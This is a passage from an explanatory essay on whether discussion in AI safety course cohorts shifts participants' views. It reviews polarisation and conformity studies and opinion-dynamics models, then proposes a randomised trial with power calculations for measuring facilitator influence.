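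Luskin and colleagues studied 2,601 pairs, each made up of one group and one issue. Members' views moved closer together in 59.5% of the pairs, but usually not by much. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation fell by an average of 0.013. It would fall by more than that in a group of 20 if two people at opposite ends of the scale each moved 0.1 towards the middle. Groups polarised, moving further from the midpoint, in only 45.4% of the pairs, and on average they moved very slightly towards it.

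Individual participants' answers changed by about 0.2 on average, a fifth of the whole scale. Advantaged members did not usually dominate, and if anything, groups moved slightly away from those members' initial views. Luskin and colleagues take these results as a sign that participants were weighing the merits of the arguments, since social pressure should have produced more regular patterns.

That inference is reasonable but indirect. Opinions that changed at random would also produce averages near zero, and some of the change probably came from the briefings and experts rather than the discussions. The definition of polarisation also makes these results less reassuring about cohorts than they seem. A group of sceptics whose average concern rose from 0.3 to 0.6 would count as having moderated, because its average moved away from the nearer end of the scale. A course could therefore win over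 every sceptic without producing any polarisation in this sense.

### Like-minded groups that moderated

Deliberative Polls mix people with different views, so they can't show what happens when everyone in a group leans the same way. *Deliberation in Group Decisions* (Jachimowicz and Puppe, 2025) studied this with 216 participants, mostly students, in groups of three. Each person first received ten points worth €5 in total and chose how to split them between themselves and a local refugee organisation. The groups then had up to 15 minutes to discuss the same choice in an anonymous chat before voting on it. Finally, each person chose again alone.

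People in groups of selfish members kept an average of 9.04 points when they chose alone. After discussion they voted to keep 7.19, but the average rose to 8.58 when they chose alone again. Groups of generous members went from 2.94 points to 3.42 and back to 2.86, changes small enough to be due to chance. Mixed groups also moderated slightly, then returned nearly to their starting point.

These groups didn't polarise, even though they had no facilitator or balanced briefing and many were like-minded. The subject probably explains a lot of this. Most people recognise an even split as fair, and it is easier to argue aloud for giving money to refugees than for keeping it. So even in a selfish group, the best available arguments went against the group's inclination, and persuasive arguments theory would predict moderation.

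The theory explains the last round less well. People persuaded by an argument should have stayed persuaded for a few more minutes, but they returned to their earlier choices. They seem more likely to have been complying with a norm of fairness, or to have felt that a group decision calls for different standards from a private one. *Deliberation and Polarization*, a later version of the paper, calls discussion a "temporary depolarizing mechanism".

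The result deserves some caution because Jachimowicz and Puppe changed their definition of a fair choice from five points to six after seeing the first round, and then reclassified the participants. Deciding what to do with €5 is also very different from estimating the chance of a catastrophe. But the experiment shows that like-minded people don't always make one another more extreme, and that what a group agrees on can poorly predict what its members do afterwards.

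### What cohorts have in common with these groups

| | Colorado | Deliberative Polls | Jachimowicz and Puppe | AI safety cohort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Like-minded | Random mix | Like-minded or mixed | People who applied to study AI safety |
| Materials | None | Balanced briefings and expert panels | None | Readings that the organisers choose |
| Moderator | None | Light moderation | None | Facilitator, usually from the field |
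| Joint decision | Groups tried to agree | None | Vote on the money | Rarely |
| Average view afterwards | More extreme | Slightly less extreme | Less extreme or unchanged, then back | Unknown |

In 1999, Sunstein attributed the lack of systematic polarisation in Deliberative Polls to their briefing materials, since participants in most laboratory studies had to supply all the arguments themselves. Cohorts have much more reading material than a Deliberative Poll, but a long reading list that mostly supports what participants already suspect wouldn't restrain polarisation. Briefings restrain it by giving a group the arguments its members lack, so they have to include good arguments for the side the group doesn't favour.

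A moderator in a Deliberative Poll mostly keeps the conversation fair, whereas a cohort facilitator often knows far more than the group and may have strong opinions. That knowledge lets a good facilitator supply a missing counterargument, but it also makes it easy to add another argument for the side that is already winning.

Cohorts are most like the Colorado groups in their membership, because members mostly agree that AI risk deserves attention. Eight people who agree on that may still disagree about when transformative AI will arrive or whether governments should slow it down. Discussion will probably polarise them more on whether AI risk deserves attention than on the other two questions, and a course could check this with a short survey before and after a session.

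Luskin and colleagues also emphasise that Deliberative Polls never ask a group for a joint decision and strongly discourage people from announcing which policy they support before the end. Cohorts mostly don't ask for a joint decision either, although BlueDot's 2024 role-play did require an agreed plan. However, they often don't discourage people from announcing their views early. A vote with names beside it, or a round in which everyone says how worried they are, is the kind of public statement that Deliberative Polls try to prevent.

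It isn't clear which of these features matters most, because the studies differ in many ways at once. Gronlund, Herne and Setala selected people with permissive or restrictive views on immigration and put some of them in like-minded groups. According to Gastil, these groups had balanced briefings and four hours to talk, and their members' opinions changed thoughtfully instead of becoming more extreme. So a like-minded cohort might avoid polarisation if it had balanced readings and enough time, even if the organisers couldn't recruit any sceptics.

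### When better reasons win

Discussion may change people's minds because the better argument tends to win. There is good evidence for this in science teaching. *Why Peer Discussion Improves Student Performance on In-Class Concept Questions* (Smith et al., 2009) studied an undergraduate genetics course in which students answered multiple-choice questions alone, discussed them with their neighbours and answered them again. After each discussion, before anyone told them the right answer, they answered a new question on the same idea, again alone.

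On average, 52% of students answered correctly before the discussion and 68% after it. On a new question, where there was no answer to copy, 73% were right, which suggests that the improvement wasn't just weaker students copying stronger ones. Of the students who had switched from a wrong answer to a right one, 77% also got the new question right. Smith and colleagues also found signs that some students learned in groups where nobody had known the answer at first, presumably by working it out together.

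The students had fully accepted what they learned, because they could apply it to a different case. Participants in an AI safety course can work through some questions together in a similar way, such as why a system trained to maximise a score might exploit a flaw in the scoring, or what an experiment actually measured. A cohort whose views converge on questions like these has probably learned something.

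Genetics students can check their answers in ways that people discussing the probability of catastrophe can't. They can compare an answer with other things they know and find the contradictions that a wrong one leads to, so they can often recognise correct reasoning when they see it. The lecturer also reveals the answer in the end, so students find out which of their neighbours' arguments to trust next time.

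No lecturer can tell participants the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe this century. Discussion is still worthwhile because participants can notice a bad inference or a missing assumption. But they cannot independently check whether the winning argument was the best available or only the best that anyone in the group knew. Confidence and fluency may also count for more when nobody can check the answer. Agreement at the end of a discussion is therefore much weaker evidence among AI safety newcomers than among geneticists.

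Peer discussion might improve participants' reasoning even if it can't settle the conclusion. A participant could end up with the same estimate but a clearer idea of what it depends on. A course that measured only changes in opinion would record no effect.

### What discussion adds to private thought

Participants could also think about the arguments alone. *Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation*, by Minozzi, Kennedy and colleagues, reports a 2017 experiment on what talking adds, conducted with constituents of two United States senators, Mike Crapo and Thom Tillis. The subject was immigration reform, and the constituents knew that the senators would receive a report on their views.

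Minozzi and colleagues analysed answers from 402 people, who all had access to the same background information and videos. Some discussed the materials in moderated online groups, typing their comments for 45 minutes to an hour. Others worked alone through a questionnaire that covered the same policies and trade-offs and was hard to rush. A control group could skip the materials.

| Outcome | Private reflection, compared with control | Group discussion, compared with control |
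|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the session | +4 points | +10 points |
| Feeling that they had learned or changed their mind | +5 points | +9 points |
| Enthusiasm about the issue | +3 points | +9 points |
| Correct answers on a factual quiz | +7 points | +4 points |
| Average across all nine outcomes | +3.3 points | +5.8 points |

Discussion had a larger overall effect than reflecting alone, mainly on how people felt. Those who discussed enjoyed it more, became more enthusiastic and were more likely to think that it had changed them. They didn't learn more facts, and their factual scores were slightly lower than those of people who reflected alone, although that difference could easily be due to chance.

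This is a reason to be careful with surveys at the end of an AI safety course. Participants who say that discussions taught them a lot may be right, but people in this experiment felt that way without knowing any more than those who had worked alone. They were also more enthusiastic, so a cohort might increase participants' motivation to work on AI safety much more than their understanding of whether the work is needed.

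The comparison is imperfect because people in the discussion groups had to turn up at a fixed time, so they may have been keener to begin with, and 32 of them never completed the survey. Minozzi and colleagues adjusted for many such differences, but not for ones they hadn't measured. They also didn't report whether people's opinions moved towards those of their group, so the experiment can't show whether discussion made opinions more alike.

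The results for knowledge were more favorable to discussion in a larger trial that Gastil describes. Carman and colleagues (2015) had 961 people discuss evidence-based medicine in 76 groups, while 377 others only read about it. Knowledge scores rose by 8% among the readers and by more in every kind of discussion group, up to 17% for those who spent three days on a panel with seven experts. Much of that 17% gain may have come from the experts and the extra days. Another of the discussion formats, a two-hour forum, is closer to a cohort's weekly call. Gastil considers the differences between the methods small.

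## Influence over successive weekly meetings

Most conformity experiments last less than an hour, but a cohort meets for weeks. An influence too small to notice in one meeting could build up over a course, or it could wear off before the next meeting. Nobody appears to have tracked an AI safety cohort's views from week to week, so the evidence comes from mathematical models of repeated discussion, a long experiment on students, and follow-up surveys of people whose groups had ended.

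### Two models of repeated discussion

The simplest model takes its name from the statistician Morris DeGroot. In each round of discussion, everyone replaces their opinion with a weighted average of the group's current opinions. For a group of n people, the rule is:

xᵢ(t + 1) = wᵢ₁x₁(t) + wᵢ₂x₂(t) + … + wᵢₙxₙ(t)

Here xᵢ(t) is person i's opinion after t rounds, such as the probability they give to an AI catastrophe. The weight wᵢⱼ, between 0 and 1, is how much person j's opinion counts for person i. People also give a weight wᵢᵢ to their own current opinion, and each person's weights add up to 1.

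If everyone gives some weight to everyone else, the group always ends in complete agreement. If one person never changes their opinion, all the others eventually adopt it, however little weight they give that person. A stubborn facilitator would therefore eventually win over every cohort, which is hard to believe.

Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen made the model more realistic by letting people stay attached to the opinion they started with:

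xᵢ(t + 1) = sᵢ[wᵢ₁x₁(t) + wᵢ₂x₂(t) + … + wᵢₙxₙ(t)] + (1 − sᵢ)xᵢ(0)

The new terms are xᵢ(0), person i's starting opinion, and sᵢ, their openness to influence. *Boundary-Value Friedkin-Johnsen Dynamics and Influence-Based Centralities on Networks* (2026) explains that someone with an openness of 0 never changes their opinion, while someone with an openness of 1 follows the DeGroot rule. People in between can disagree indefinitely.

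### A cohort of five

Suppose five participants start with estimates of 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% for the chance of an AI catastrophe, and the facilitator stays at 40%. Each participant gives equal weight to their starting view and to social input. The facilitator's view makes up 30% of the social input, and the average of all the participants' current views, including the person's own, makes up the other 70%. These weights are invented for illustration, since nobody has measured the real ones in a cohort.

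The participants' average is 13.4% at first, so the social input in the first round is 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 13.4, or 21.4%. Each participant moves halfway from their starting view to that figure, and the average rises to 17.4%. This raises the social input for the next round, but by less each time. The average m stops moving when

m = 0.5 × 13.4 + 0.5 × (0.3 × 40 + 0.7m)

which gives about 19.5%.

| | Start | After one round | Settled view | Settled view with no weight on the facilitator |
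|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant 1 | 2% | 11.7% | 13.8% | 7.7% |
| Participant 2 | 5% | 13.2% | 15.3% | 9.2% |
| Participant 3 | 10% | 15.7% | 17.8% | 11.7% |
| Participant 4 | 20% | 20.7% | 22.8% | 16.7% |
| Participant 5 | 30% | 25.7% | 27.8% | 21.7% |
| Average | 13.4% | 17.4% | 19.5% | 13.4% |
| Range | 28 points | 14 points | 14 points | 14 points |

The range halves even if participants ignore the facilitator, but the average moves only if they listen. Convergence alone is therefore not evidence that anyone has pushed the group in a particular direction.

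Individual changes can mislead too. The participant who started at 30% ends at 27.8%, further from the facilitator's 40%, and might conclude that the facilitator had no effect on them. But without the facilitator they would have dropped to 21.7%.

The size of the shift depends heavily on the invented weights. If the facilitator made up 10% of the social input instead of 30%, the average would settle at 15.8%. A shift in the average could also come from something other than the facilitator, because a reading list that consistently supported 40% would have the same effect in the equations.

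People's views can converge even when they don't meet. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) analysed a 2022 Deliberative Poll about the metaverse in 32 countries. A control group of 6,101 people answered the same survey twice, with no briefing or discussion in between. Their disagreement, measured by the variance of their answers, increased on only two of 71 questions and typically fell by about 7%. Among people who took part in the discussions, disagreement increased on 28 questions. If participants' views converged slightly during a course, its organisers would need a similar control group before attributing this to the meetings.

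### From one week to the next

The example assumes that participants stay anchored to the view they held before the course. By week four, though, someone may be anchored to their week-three view instead. *Intransigence or compromise* (Wang, Sennhed and colleagues, 2026) studies a version of the model in which the opinions at the end of one discussion become the starting opinions for the next.

If the views of the cohort of five settle fully in each meeting and members treat the result as their new starting point, their average estimate rises from 13.4% to 19.5% in the first week, then to 24.3%, 27.9%, 30.7% and 32.8% over the next four. By the end of week five, the highest and lowest estimates are less than one percentage point apart. The facilitator has no more influence in any one meeting than before, but participants' original views no longer limit how far their estimates move.

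Without the facilitator, the same five people's estimates would still be within one percentage point of one another after five weeks, but they would be near 13.4%. The five might feel equally sure of their shared conclusion with or without the facilitator.

A stubborn participant can also have a large effect. Wang and colleagues give an example with five people, one of whom starts at 1 and the other four at 0. If everyone is equally willing to compromise, the group eventually agrees on the average, 0.2. In Wang and colleagues' own version, someone too far from the group's median refuses to move until the others come closer. The dissenter holds out for one discussion while the other four move to about 0.64, and the group then agrees on 0.71.

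In the cohort, this could work against the facilitator. If the participant at 2% also never moved, and everyone else started each meeting from their latest view, the other four would move toward about 28% instead of 40%. But such a participant would need to keep attending and being heard, and people who find a course unconvincing are free to leave.

### Fifteen discussions in a row

*Countering Election Sway* (2025) reports that Friedkin and Francesco Bullo regard the Friedkin-Johnsen model as the only one of its kind that researchers have tested in a consistent series of experiments on people. Friedkin is not a neutral judge of a model he helped develop, but the experiments are useful. The most relevant one is in *A Theory of the Evolution of Social Power* (Friedkin, Jia and Bullo, 2016), because its groups discussed many issues in succession.

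In one study, 120 American undergraduates in 30 groups of four discussed 15 dilemmas in random order. For each dilemma, they decided how confident a person should be of success before choosing a risky option with a high payoff over a safer one. The students privately recorded an answer between 0 and 100 before each discussion and again afterwards. Each student then divided 100 units of influence among the group's members, including themselves, to show how much each had affected their final answer.

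Friedkin and colleagues used the model to calculate each final answer from the starting answers and these weights, without adjusting the model to fit. The calculated and actual answers had a correlation of 0.87, and the calculated and actual changes had a correlation of 0.81. These figures are weaker evidence for the model than they look, because the students assigned the weights after the discussion. A student who had just moved towards a confident groupmate would naturally credit that groupmate, so the weights partly reflected changes that had already happened.

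The experiment was mainly meant to test whether influence builds on itself. Friedkin and colleagues proposed that people who sway a group on one issue become more assertive on the next, while people who fail to sway it become more accommodating. If this continues long enough, one member should end up with nearly all the influence. An exception is a group in which everyone gives everyone else the same weight.

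A member's influence here is the share that their starting opinion contributed to the whole group's final opinions. The four members' shares add up to 100%, so the average is 25%. Students with more influence in past discussions tended to have more in later ones, and this link grew stronger over time. A student whose average share so far was ten percentage points higher than another's was likely to have a share about two points higher in the second discussion and about nine points higher in the fifteenth.

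Part of that growth could arise even if nobody's behaviour changed. Some students are probably more persuasive than others from the start, and an average over 14 discussions identifies them better than a single discussion does. Influence in the previous discussion didn't become a significantly better predictor as the sequence went on, which supports this explanation.

Other results do suggest that the groups changed. Over time, more students gave themselves all 100 units to indicate that nobody else had affected their answer. The share of possible links between members that carried any influence fell from 84% in the first discussion to 67% by the eleventh, then rose slightly. Discussions also shortened from about 15 minutes to about 11, perhaps because the groups had become more efficient or the students were tired.

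The groups moved only partway towards having a single dominant member. Of the 450 discussions, 37% ended in disagreement, 32% in agreement on an opinion that someone had held at the start, and 31% in a compromise. Groups were no more likely to agree at the end of the sequence than at the beginning.

A cohort's facilitator would start with more influence, because participants expect the facilitator to know more. A participant who argues well in week one could also gain influence that carries over to subjects they know less about. But Friedkin and colleagues expect influence to build up in groups that want consensus and see failure to reach it as a problem, and few cohorts have to agree on anything. Their experiment also took hours rather than weeks, and the groups had no leader.

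Concentrated influence doesn't always make a group less accurate. ZME Science reports an experiment in which small groups repeatedly answered questions and could revise their answers after learning the others' answers. People copied members who performed well, even when those members disagreed with the majority. A cohort estimating the probability of catastrophe can't choose whom to copy this way, because nobody has a record of being right about it.

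### What the models leave out

A weight in these equations measures how much one person influences another, but not why. Participants might give the facilitator a weight of 30% because the facilitator explained an experiment clearly, or because they hope for an introduction to an employer. The model gives 19.5% in both cases, though most people would welcome the first kind of influence and worry about the second.

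The reasons people give seem to matter. In another part of their study, Goyal and colleagues examined 116 online discussion groups run with American colleges and universities, using a language model to rate 6,232 statements. Groups in which people spoke more favourably about a proposal moved further in its favour, and so did members who hadn't spoken about it themselves. This link was stronger when the statements were better justified. However, the justification rating measured whether speakers gave examples or anecdotes, which can be persuasive without being representative. The results are also correlations, so some people may have changed their minds while reading the briefing materials and then spoken accordingly.

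The equations don't separate compliance from acceptance either, because they give the same numbers in both cases. *Opinion Dynamics* (2025) interprets the starting opinion in the Friedkin-Johnsen model as a fixed private view, and the moving opinion as what the person says in public. On this interpretation, the participant who began at 2% still believes 2% at the end of the course but says 13.8%.

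Averaging also keeps everyone within the range of views that the group, including the facilitator, started with, but real people can move outside that range, for example when they pool separate pieces of evidence that point the same way.

Finally, the models omit everything that happens outside the group. Participants read the news, use AI at work and talk to friends between meetings. If an AI company announced a surprising result in the third week of a course, estimates might rise in every cohort, and anyone fitting one of these models to the data could mistake the rise for the facilitators' influence.

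### After the group breaks up

Some conformity fades within days. In *Conformity to the Opinions of Other People*, Huang, Kendrick and Yu (2014) had Chinese students rate the attractiveness of faces, then showed them a supposed average of their peers' ratings. The students rated 280 photographs and the peer group supposedly had 200 members, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Personal Judgments Are Swayed by Group Opinion, but Only for 3 Days*. When students rated the faces again, the group's influence was still detectable up to three days later, but not after a week or three months.

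Huang, Kendrick and Yu took this as evidence of a real but short-lived change in private opinion, because mere compliance shouldn't have lasted for days. If views about AI changed in the same way, this kind of influence would have time to wear off between weekly meetings, but not between the meetings of a course held on five consecutive days. A survey on the last day of an intensive course would then measure participants' views when the influence was strongest. But the students were given only a number for each of many faces, without any reasons, and people may remember an argument for AI risk for much longer.

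The effects of longer and more intense contact can also fade. *Does Integration Change Gender Attitudes?* (Dahl, Kotsadam and Rooth, 2021) studied Norwegian army squads, some of which had women randomly assigned to them. After eight weeks of living and working together, men in mixed squads were 14 percentage points more likely than men in all-male squads to think that mixed teams perform at least as well as single-sex ones. Six months later, the two groups' attitudes no longer differed. Dahl and colleagues concluded that such effects are unlikely to last without continuing intensive contact. The squads weren't discussion groups, but they spent far more time together than any cohort does.

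*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) followed 523 American voters who spent a long weekend in 2019 discussing national policy in small groups. Their views changed significantly in all five policy areas, while those of a control group of 844 hardly changed. Ten months later, the participants had moved most of the way back and no longer clearly differed from the control group. Fishkin and colleagues point out that participants had returned to their usual friends and media during a bitter election campaign.

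Participants' interest in politics lasted better than their opinions did. CDDRL's *The Lasting Effects of Deliberation on Civic Engagement*, a summary from the Stanford centre where some of the researchers work, says participants were more likely than the control group to follow the campaign and to believe their political opinions mattered. A year later, they also favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28 points, compared with four points in the control group. Similarly, someone could leave an AI safety course, return to their original estimate of the risk, and still read about AI every week or apply for a job in the field.

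Lengyel, Göncz and Vépy-Schlemmer (2022) found that most of the changes after another Deliberative Poll were temporary but some lasted. Alice Siu, who also worked on the 2019 study, reports that some changes of opinion lasted among more than 400 young voters who met for a Deliberative Poll in July 2024, although the follow-up surveys took place only a few months later, around that year's election.

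The closest match to a cohort's timetable is a citizens' panel on climate and energy in Edmonton, Canada. It met for 42 hours over six Saturdays, and 55 of its 66 members stayed to the end. Members heard from different sides, discussed the city's options and agreed on recommendations. Boulianne, Loptson and Kahane (2018), in *Citizen Panels and Opinion Polls*, surveyed them before the panel, at its end and six months later.

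| Average support, from 1 to 4 | Before | At the end | Six months later | Public poll at that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-efficient travel | 3.57 | 3.29 | 3.22 | 3.27 |
| Renewable energy | 3.69 | 3.40 | 3.37 | 3.26 |
| Reducing greenhouse gases | 3.49 | 3.49 | 3.31 | 3.22 |
| Energy-efficient buildings | 3.80 | 3.69 | 3.63 | 3.36 |
| Denser development | 3.13 | 3.24 | 3.20 | 2.89 |

Several weeks of meetings made a fairly enthusiastic group more cautious. Support for energy-efficient travel and renewable energy fell and was still lower six months later. Support for the other three policies did not change significantly. Members mostly still agreed with the policies but were less likely to agree strongly.

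The evidence is weak because each question had fewer than 50 answers and there was no control group at the start. Both falls were close to the usual threshold for statistical significance, and people who begin near the top of a scale have little room to move except down. Still, Boulianne and colleagues offer a plausible reason why these changes lasted when others faded. The panel had moved towards the opinions of the general public, so everyday conversations would have reinforced members' new views.

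If that is right, how long a cohort's influence lasts depends largely on what participants do next. Those who return to colleagues who never discuss AI risk may drift back towards their old views, while those who join a local AI safety group, take another course or find a job in the field will keep hearing the views they met in the cohort. Their change of mind may last for years, but it would be hard to tell how much of it was still due to the original cohort of eight.

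## Telling social influence from learning and self-selection

At the end of a course, it is hard to tell what has changed a participant's mind. Someone who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% beforehand and now says 15% may have learned, for example, how a system can pick up the wrong goal from a sensible reward. They may have noticed that everyone else on the call said at least 20%, and not wanted to seem naive. Perhaps they signed up because they had already begun to worry, and would have reached 15% by reading at home. Alarming news about AI that month may also have raised their estimate.

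A survey before and after the course would record the same rise of ten percentage points whether it came from social influence, learning or self-selection, and more than one of these can apply to the same person. In the 2021 organisers' survey, many more respondents became more concerned than less concerned, but the results can't show which explanations apply.

### News and earlier leanings

The news can matter a lot, as autumn 2026 shows. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, regularly updates its predictions of when AI will reach certain levels of ability. On 16 August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that these predictions had hardly changed. On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved them to much earlier dates.

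Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given even odds that AI would surpass the best human AI researchers before 2029. Now the whole team thought this would probably happen in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. Their main reason was an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate.

A participant who began a five-week course in late October might have heard about METR's estimate halfway through. If they finished expecting transformative AI five years sooner, researchers using a before-and-after survey could mistake the estimate's effect for the facilitator's influence.

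Researchers need a comparison group that answers the same questions in the same weeks. BlueDot runs courses monthly, so it could accept more applicants than it has places for and randomly ask some to wait for the next round. Both groups would then include people whose worry was already growing. Last spring's participants would be unsuitable because they read different news, as would members of the public, who didn't choose to study AI risk.

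People taking a course probably follow AI news more closely than people waiting for one. The course causes this extra attention, but that doesn't show that anyone gave in to the facilitator or the group.

Dropouts can also distort the results. Suppose five of ten participants rate their concern at 2 out of 10 and the other five at 8. If three of the unconcerned people drop out, the average rises from 5 to 6.3 without anyone changing their mind. Researchers can avoid this mistake by comparing each person's answers with their own earlier ones. But if people who are becoming less worried are more likely to quit, this comparison will still overstate the course's effect, so the final survey should go to dropouts too.

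### The reflection problem

Cohort members often have similar views by the end of a course, but it is hard to tell whether social influence is the cause. The economist Charles Manski calls this the reflection problem. In *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (2006), he compares it to watching a person and their mirror image move together. Someone who knew nothing about optics or human behaviour couldn't tell whether the image moved the person, the person moved the image, or something else moved both, however long they watched.

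In a cohort, each member's view may depend on the group's average, which is itself made up of the members' views. Suppose five people finish a course rating their concern at 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, an average of 6. They might have given the same ratings if they had studied alone. Or they might have said 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 alone, and each reached their final rating by adding 3, half of the group's average.

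Suppose that people would average *a* on their own and that each adds a fraction *b* of the group's average, *m*. Then *m* = *a* + *bm*, so *m* = *a* / (1 − *b*). An average of 6 fits *a* = 6 with no influence (*b* = 0), but it also fits *a* = 3 with *b* = 0.5 and infinitely many other pairs.

Surveying more cohorts doesn't necessarily help distinguish social influence from learning and self-selection. *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (Manski, 1991) shows that researchers can't work out whose behaviour affects whose from the behaviour alone. Even if they already know, they can measure the influence only under fairly special conditions.

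Ratings from before the course would show whether the five people started at 1 to 5 or at 4 to 8. But if everyone's rating rose by three points, the cause could still be the other members, the readings or the news.

The way organisers formed cohorts in 2021 made it harder to tell social influence from learning and self-selection. They put people with similar knowledge and experience into pools of 15 and gave each pool three facilitators of similar standing. An algorithm then looked for weekly times that suited five participants and a facilitator, which tended to group people from nearby time zones.

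A cohort might therefore have consisted of five European machine learning students who read the same blogs and already had similar views about AI. Their facilitator might have had a similar background. If all six agreed at the end of the course, they might already have agreed before they met.

Organisers can keep the benefits of matching and still assign people at random by forming pools of people with similar experience and free hours, then drawing cohorts by lot within each pool. *Estimation and Inference for Peer Effects under Conditional Random Assignment* (Zeng, 2026) develops methods for studying such groups. One method checks whether the assignment was really random by testing whether group members resemble one another in characteristics they had before joining. In data on university study groups, five of six such tests found no evidence against random assignment.

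If one facilitator spends 20 minutes on a frightening news story, the whole cohort may become more worried without the members influencing one another. With random assignment, a researcher could attribute the change to being in that cohort, but would still struggle to say how much came from the facilitator and how much from peers.

### A trial that could separate the causes

A trial could take the following steps.

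1. Before the first reading, participants privately rate several named cruxes, such as the chance that transformative AI will arrive by 2035 and whether governments should slow AI development. A researcher outside the course keeps the answers, and neither facilitators nor staff who scout for talent can see them.
2. Facilitators answer the same questions before they meet any participants.
3. Within each pool, the organisers randomly assign participants to cohorts and cohorts to facilitators, as Humphreys and colleagues did with discussion leaders in São Tomé. They also choose some applicants at random to wait for the next round.
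4. The researcher randomly asks half of the facilitators to withhold their views on the cruxes throughout the course. The others can share theirs as they normally would. Recordings show who followed the instructions.
5. Participants repeat the private ratings at the end of the course and again six months later. People on the waiting list answer when the first group finishes.
6. Participants write the best case they can for a position they reject. People who hold that position grade the answers without knowing who wrote them.

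The main question is whether participants move towards their own facilitator's recorded view. The average change across all cohorts could hide this, because a facilitator who expects AGI in 2028 may make one cohort's estimates earlier while a facilitator who expects it in 2045 makes another's later. The trial would therefore need facilitators who disagree, and a course that hires only people worried about AI might have to recruit a few sceptics.

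If participants move towards their facilitator's view only when the facilitator is free to share it, stating the view probably causes the shift. If they move just as far when the facilitator withholds it, they may be guessing it from the questions, or the facilitator may be steering the discussion in another way. If every cohort moves by the same amount whoever leads it, the readings or the news are better explanations, and comparing participants with people on the waiting list helps to separate those two. Facilitators can still be compared after six months, but the waiting list can't be used then because the people on it will have taken the course.

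Private ratings that last for six months would suggest acceptance rather than compliance. But a participant can sincerely accept a view because they trust the facilitator, without understanding the reasons for it. The sixth step partly checks for this. Someone who has become more worried and can still explain why an informed sceptic isn't worried has probably weighed the arguments. A poor answer is harder to interpret, since the curriculum may never have covered the sceptic's case. Participants should also do the same task before the course, so that good writers don't get credit for skill they already had.

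Researchers could add a rating after participants have done the week's reading but before they meet. An experiment in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) shows why this is useful. People who reflected on an issue with an AI's guidance before discussing it in a group changed their opinions less during the discussion than a control group did. From start to finish, however, the two groups changed by almost the same amount, 0.73 and 0.79 points on a seven-point scale, so ratings taken only at the start and end would not have shown the difference.

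Another clue, suggested by Goyal and colleagues, is whether the order of participants from most to least worried changes. Under simple conformity, one would expect everyone to move the same fraction of the way towards the average, which leaves the order unchanged. If people respond to particular arguments, some may overtake others. In a 2023 Deliberative Poll on generative AI, participants' order changed more than a control group's on 93% of the 44 questions. A change in order can't settle the matter for a cohort, because it would also happen if people differed in how easily they give in to pressure.

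It would be hard to keep participants with their assigned facilitators throughout the trial. Facilitators fall ill, and *Challenges in the design, planning and implementation of trials evaluating group interventions* describes a trial in which four different people led one group's sessions. In 2021, the organisers found another cohort for participants who missed their own meeting. If the trial did the same, someone whose facilitator was withholding views could spend a week with one who wasn't. The usual remedy is to analyse participants by the facilitator they were originally assigned, which tends to make any real effect look smaller.

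### How many cohorts it would need

A well-designed trial can still be too small to find anything. J-PAL's *Power calculations* gives a formula for the smallest effect that a trial of groups can reliably detect. When half the cohorts have facilitators who withhold their views, it becomes:

smallest detectable effect = 2.8 × √(4 × [1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*] / *N*)

*N* is the total number of participants and *m* is the number in each cohort. The 4 comes from splitting the cohorts equally. The effect is measured in standard deviations of participants' ratings. If their estimates of the chance of catastrophe have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, an effect of 0.5 is 10 percentage points.

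The 2.8 combines two conventions. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of reporting an effect when there is none, and want an 80% chance (the study's power) of detecting an effect of the stated size if it exists.

*ρ* is the within-cohort correlation, the share of the total variation in ratings that comes from differences between cohorts. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* explains it with students' exam grades. The correlation would be 1 if all the students in each seminar group got the same grade as their groupmates, and 0 if their grades were independent of their groupmates'.

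The term in square brackets, called the design effect, accounts for this similarity. With a correlation of 0.1 and five people in each cohort, it is 1 + 4 × 0.1, or 1.4. A trial with 28 such cohorts, one for each facilitator in 2021, would have 140 participants but only as much information as 100 unrelated people. Its smallest detectable effect would be 2.8 × √(4 × 1.4 / 140), or 0.56 standard deviations. With 100 cohorts of eight, the design effect would be 1.7 and the smallest detectable effect would be 2.8 × √(4 × 1.7 / 800), or about 0.26 standard deviations.

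If hearing the facilitator's views moves participants' estimates by six points (0.3 standard deviations, assuming a standard deviation of 20 points), the smaller trial would have about a one-in-three chance of detecting the effect, and the larger trial about a 90% chance. Finding no effect in the smaller trial therefore would not show that facilitators have no influence.

Nobody knows the correlation in AI safety cohorts, but 0.1 is a reasonable guess. *Effectiveness, cost-effectiveness and implementation of WHO psychological interventions for migrant populations* reports correlations between 0.06 and 0.14 in an earlier trial of a psychological programme for facilitated groups. Across that range, the smaller trial could detect effects as small as 0.53 to 0.59 standard deviations, and the larger one 0.24 to 0.28.

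Missing answers and facilitators who don't follow instructions could matter more.

| Trial, with a correlation of 0.1 | Smallest detectable effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| 28 cohorts of five | 0.56 |
| The same, but only half the participants answer the final survey | 0.72 |
| 28 cohorts of unlimited size | 0.33 |
| 100 cohorts of eight | 0.26 |
| The same, but only half the participants answer the final survey | 0.32 |
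| The same, with full answers, but 20% of facilitators in each half do the opposite of what the trial intends | 0.43 |

The trial could realistically lose half the answers, as happened in 2021. Facilitators may also behave more alike than planned. Some of those asked to withhold their views will reveal them by accident, and some who are free to share theirs will keep quiet because BlueDot looks for people who lead by asking questions.

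The row for cohorts of unlimited size reflects a point in *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* (Hemming, Girling and colleagues, 2011). When the number of groups is fixed, adding people to each one improves statistical power less and less. Some effects can't be detected however many people take part, so a course needs more cohorts to detect small effects.

Researchers can also use the ratings from before the course to account for differences that participants brought with them. If early and late ratings had a correlation of 0.7, the smaller trial could detect effects as small as roughly 0.40 to 0.45 standard deviations, instead of 0.56. A five-minute survey before the first reading would therefore be very useful for a course with few cohorts.

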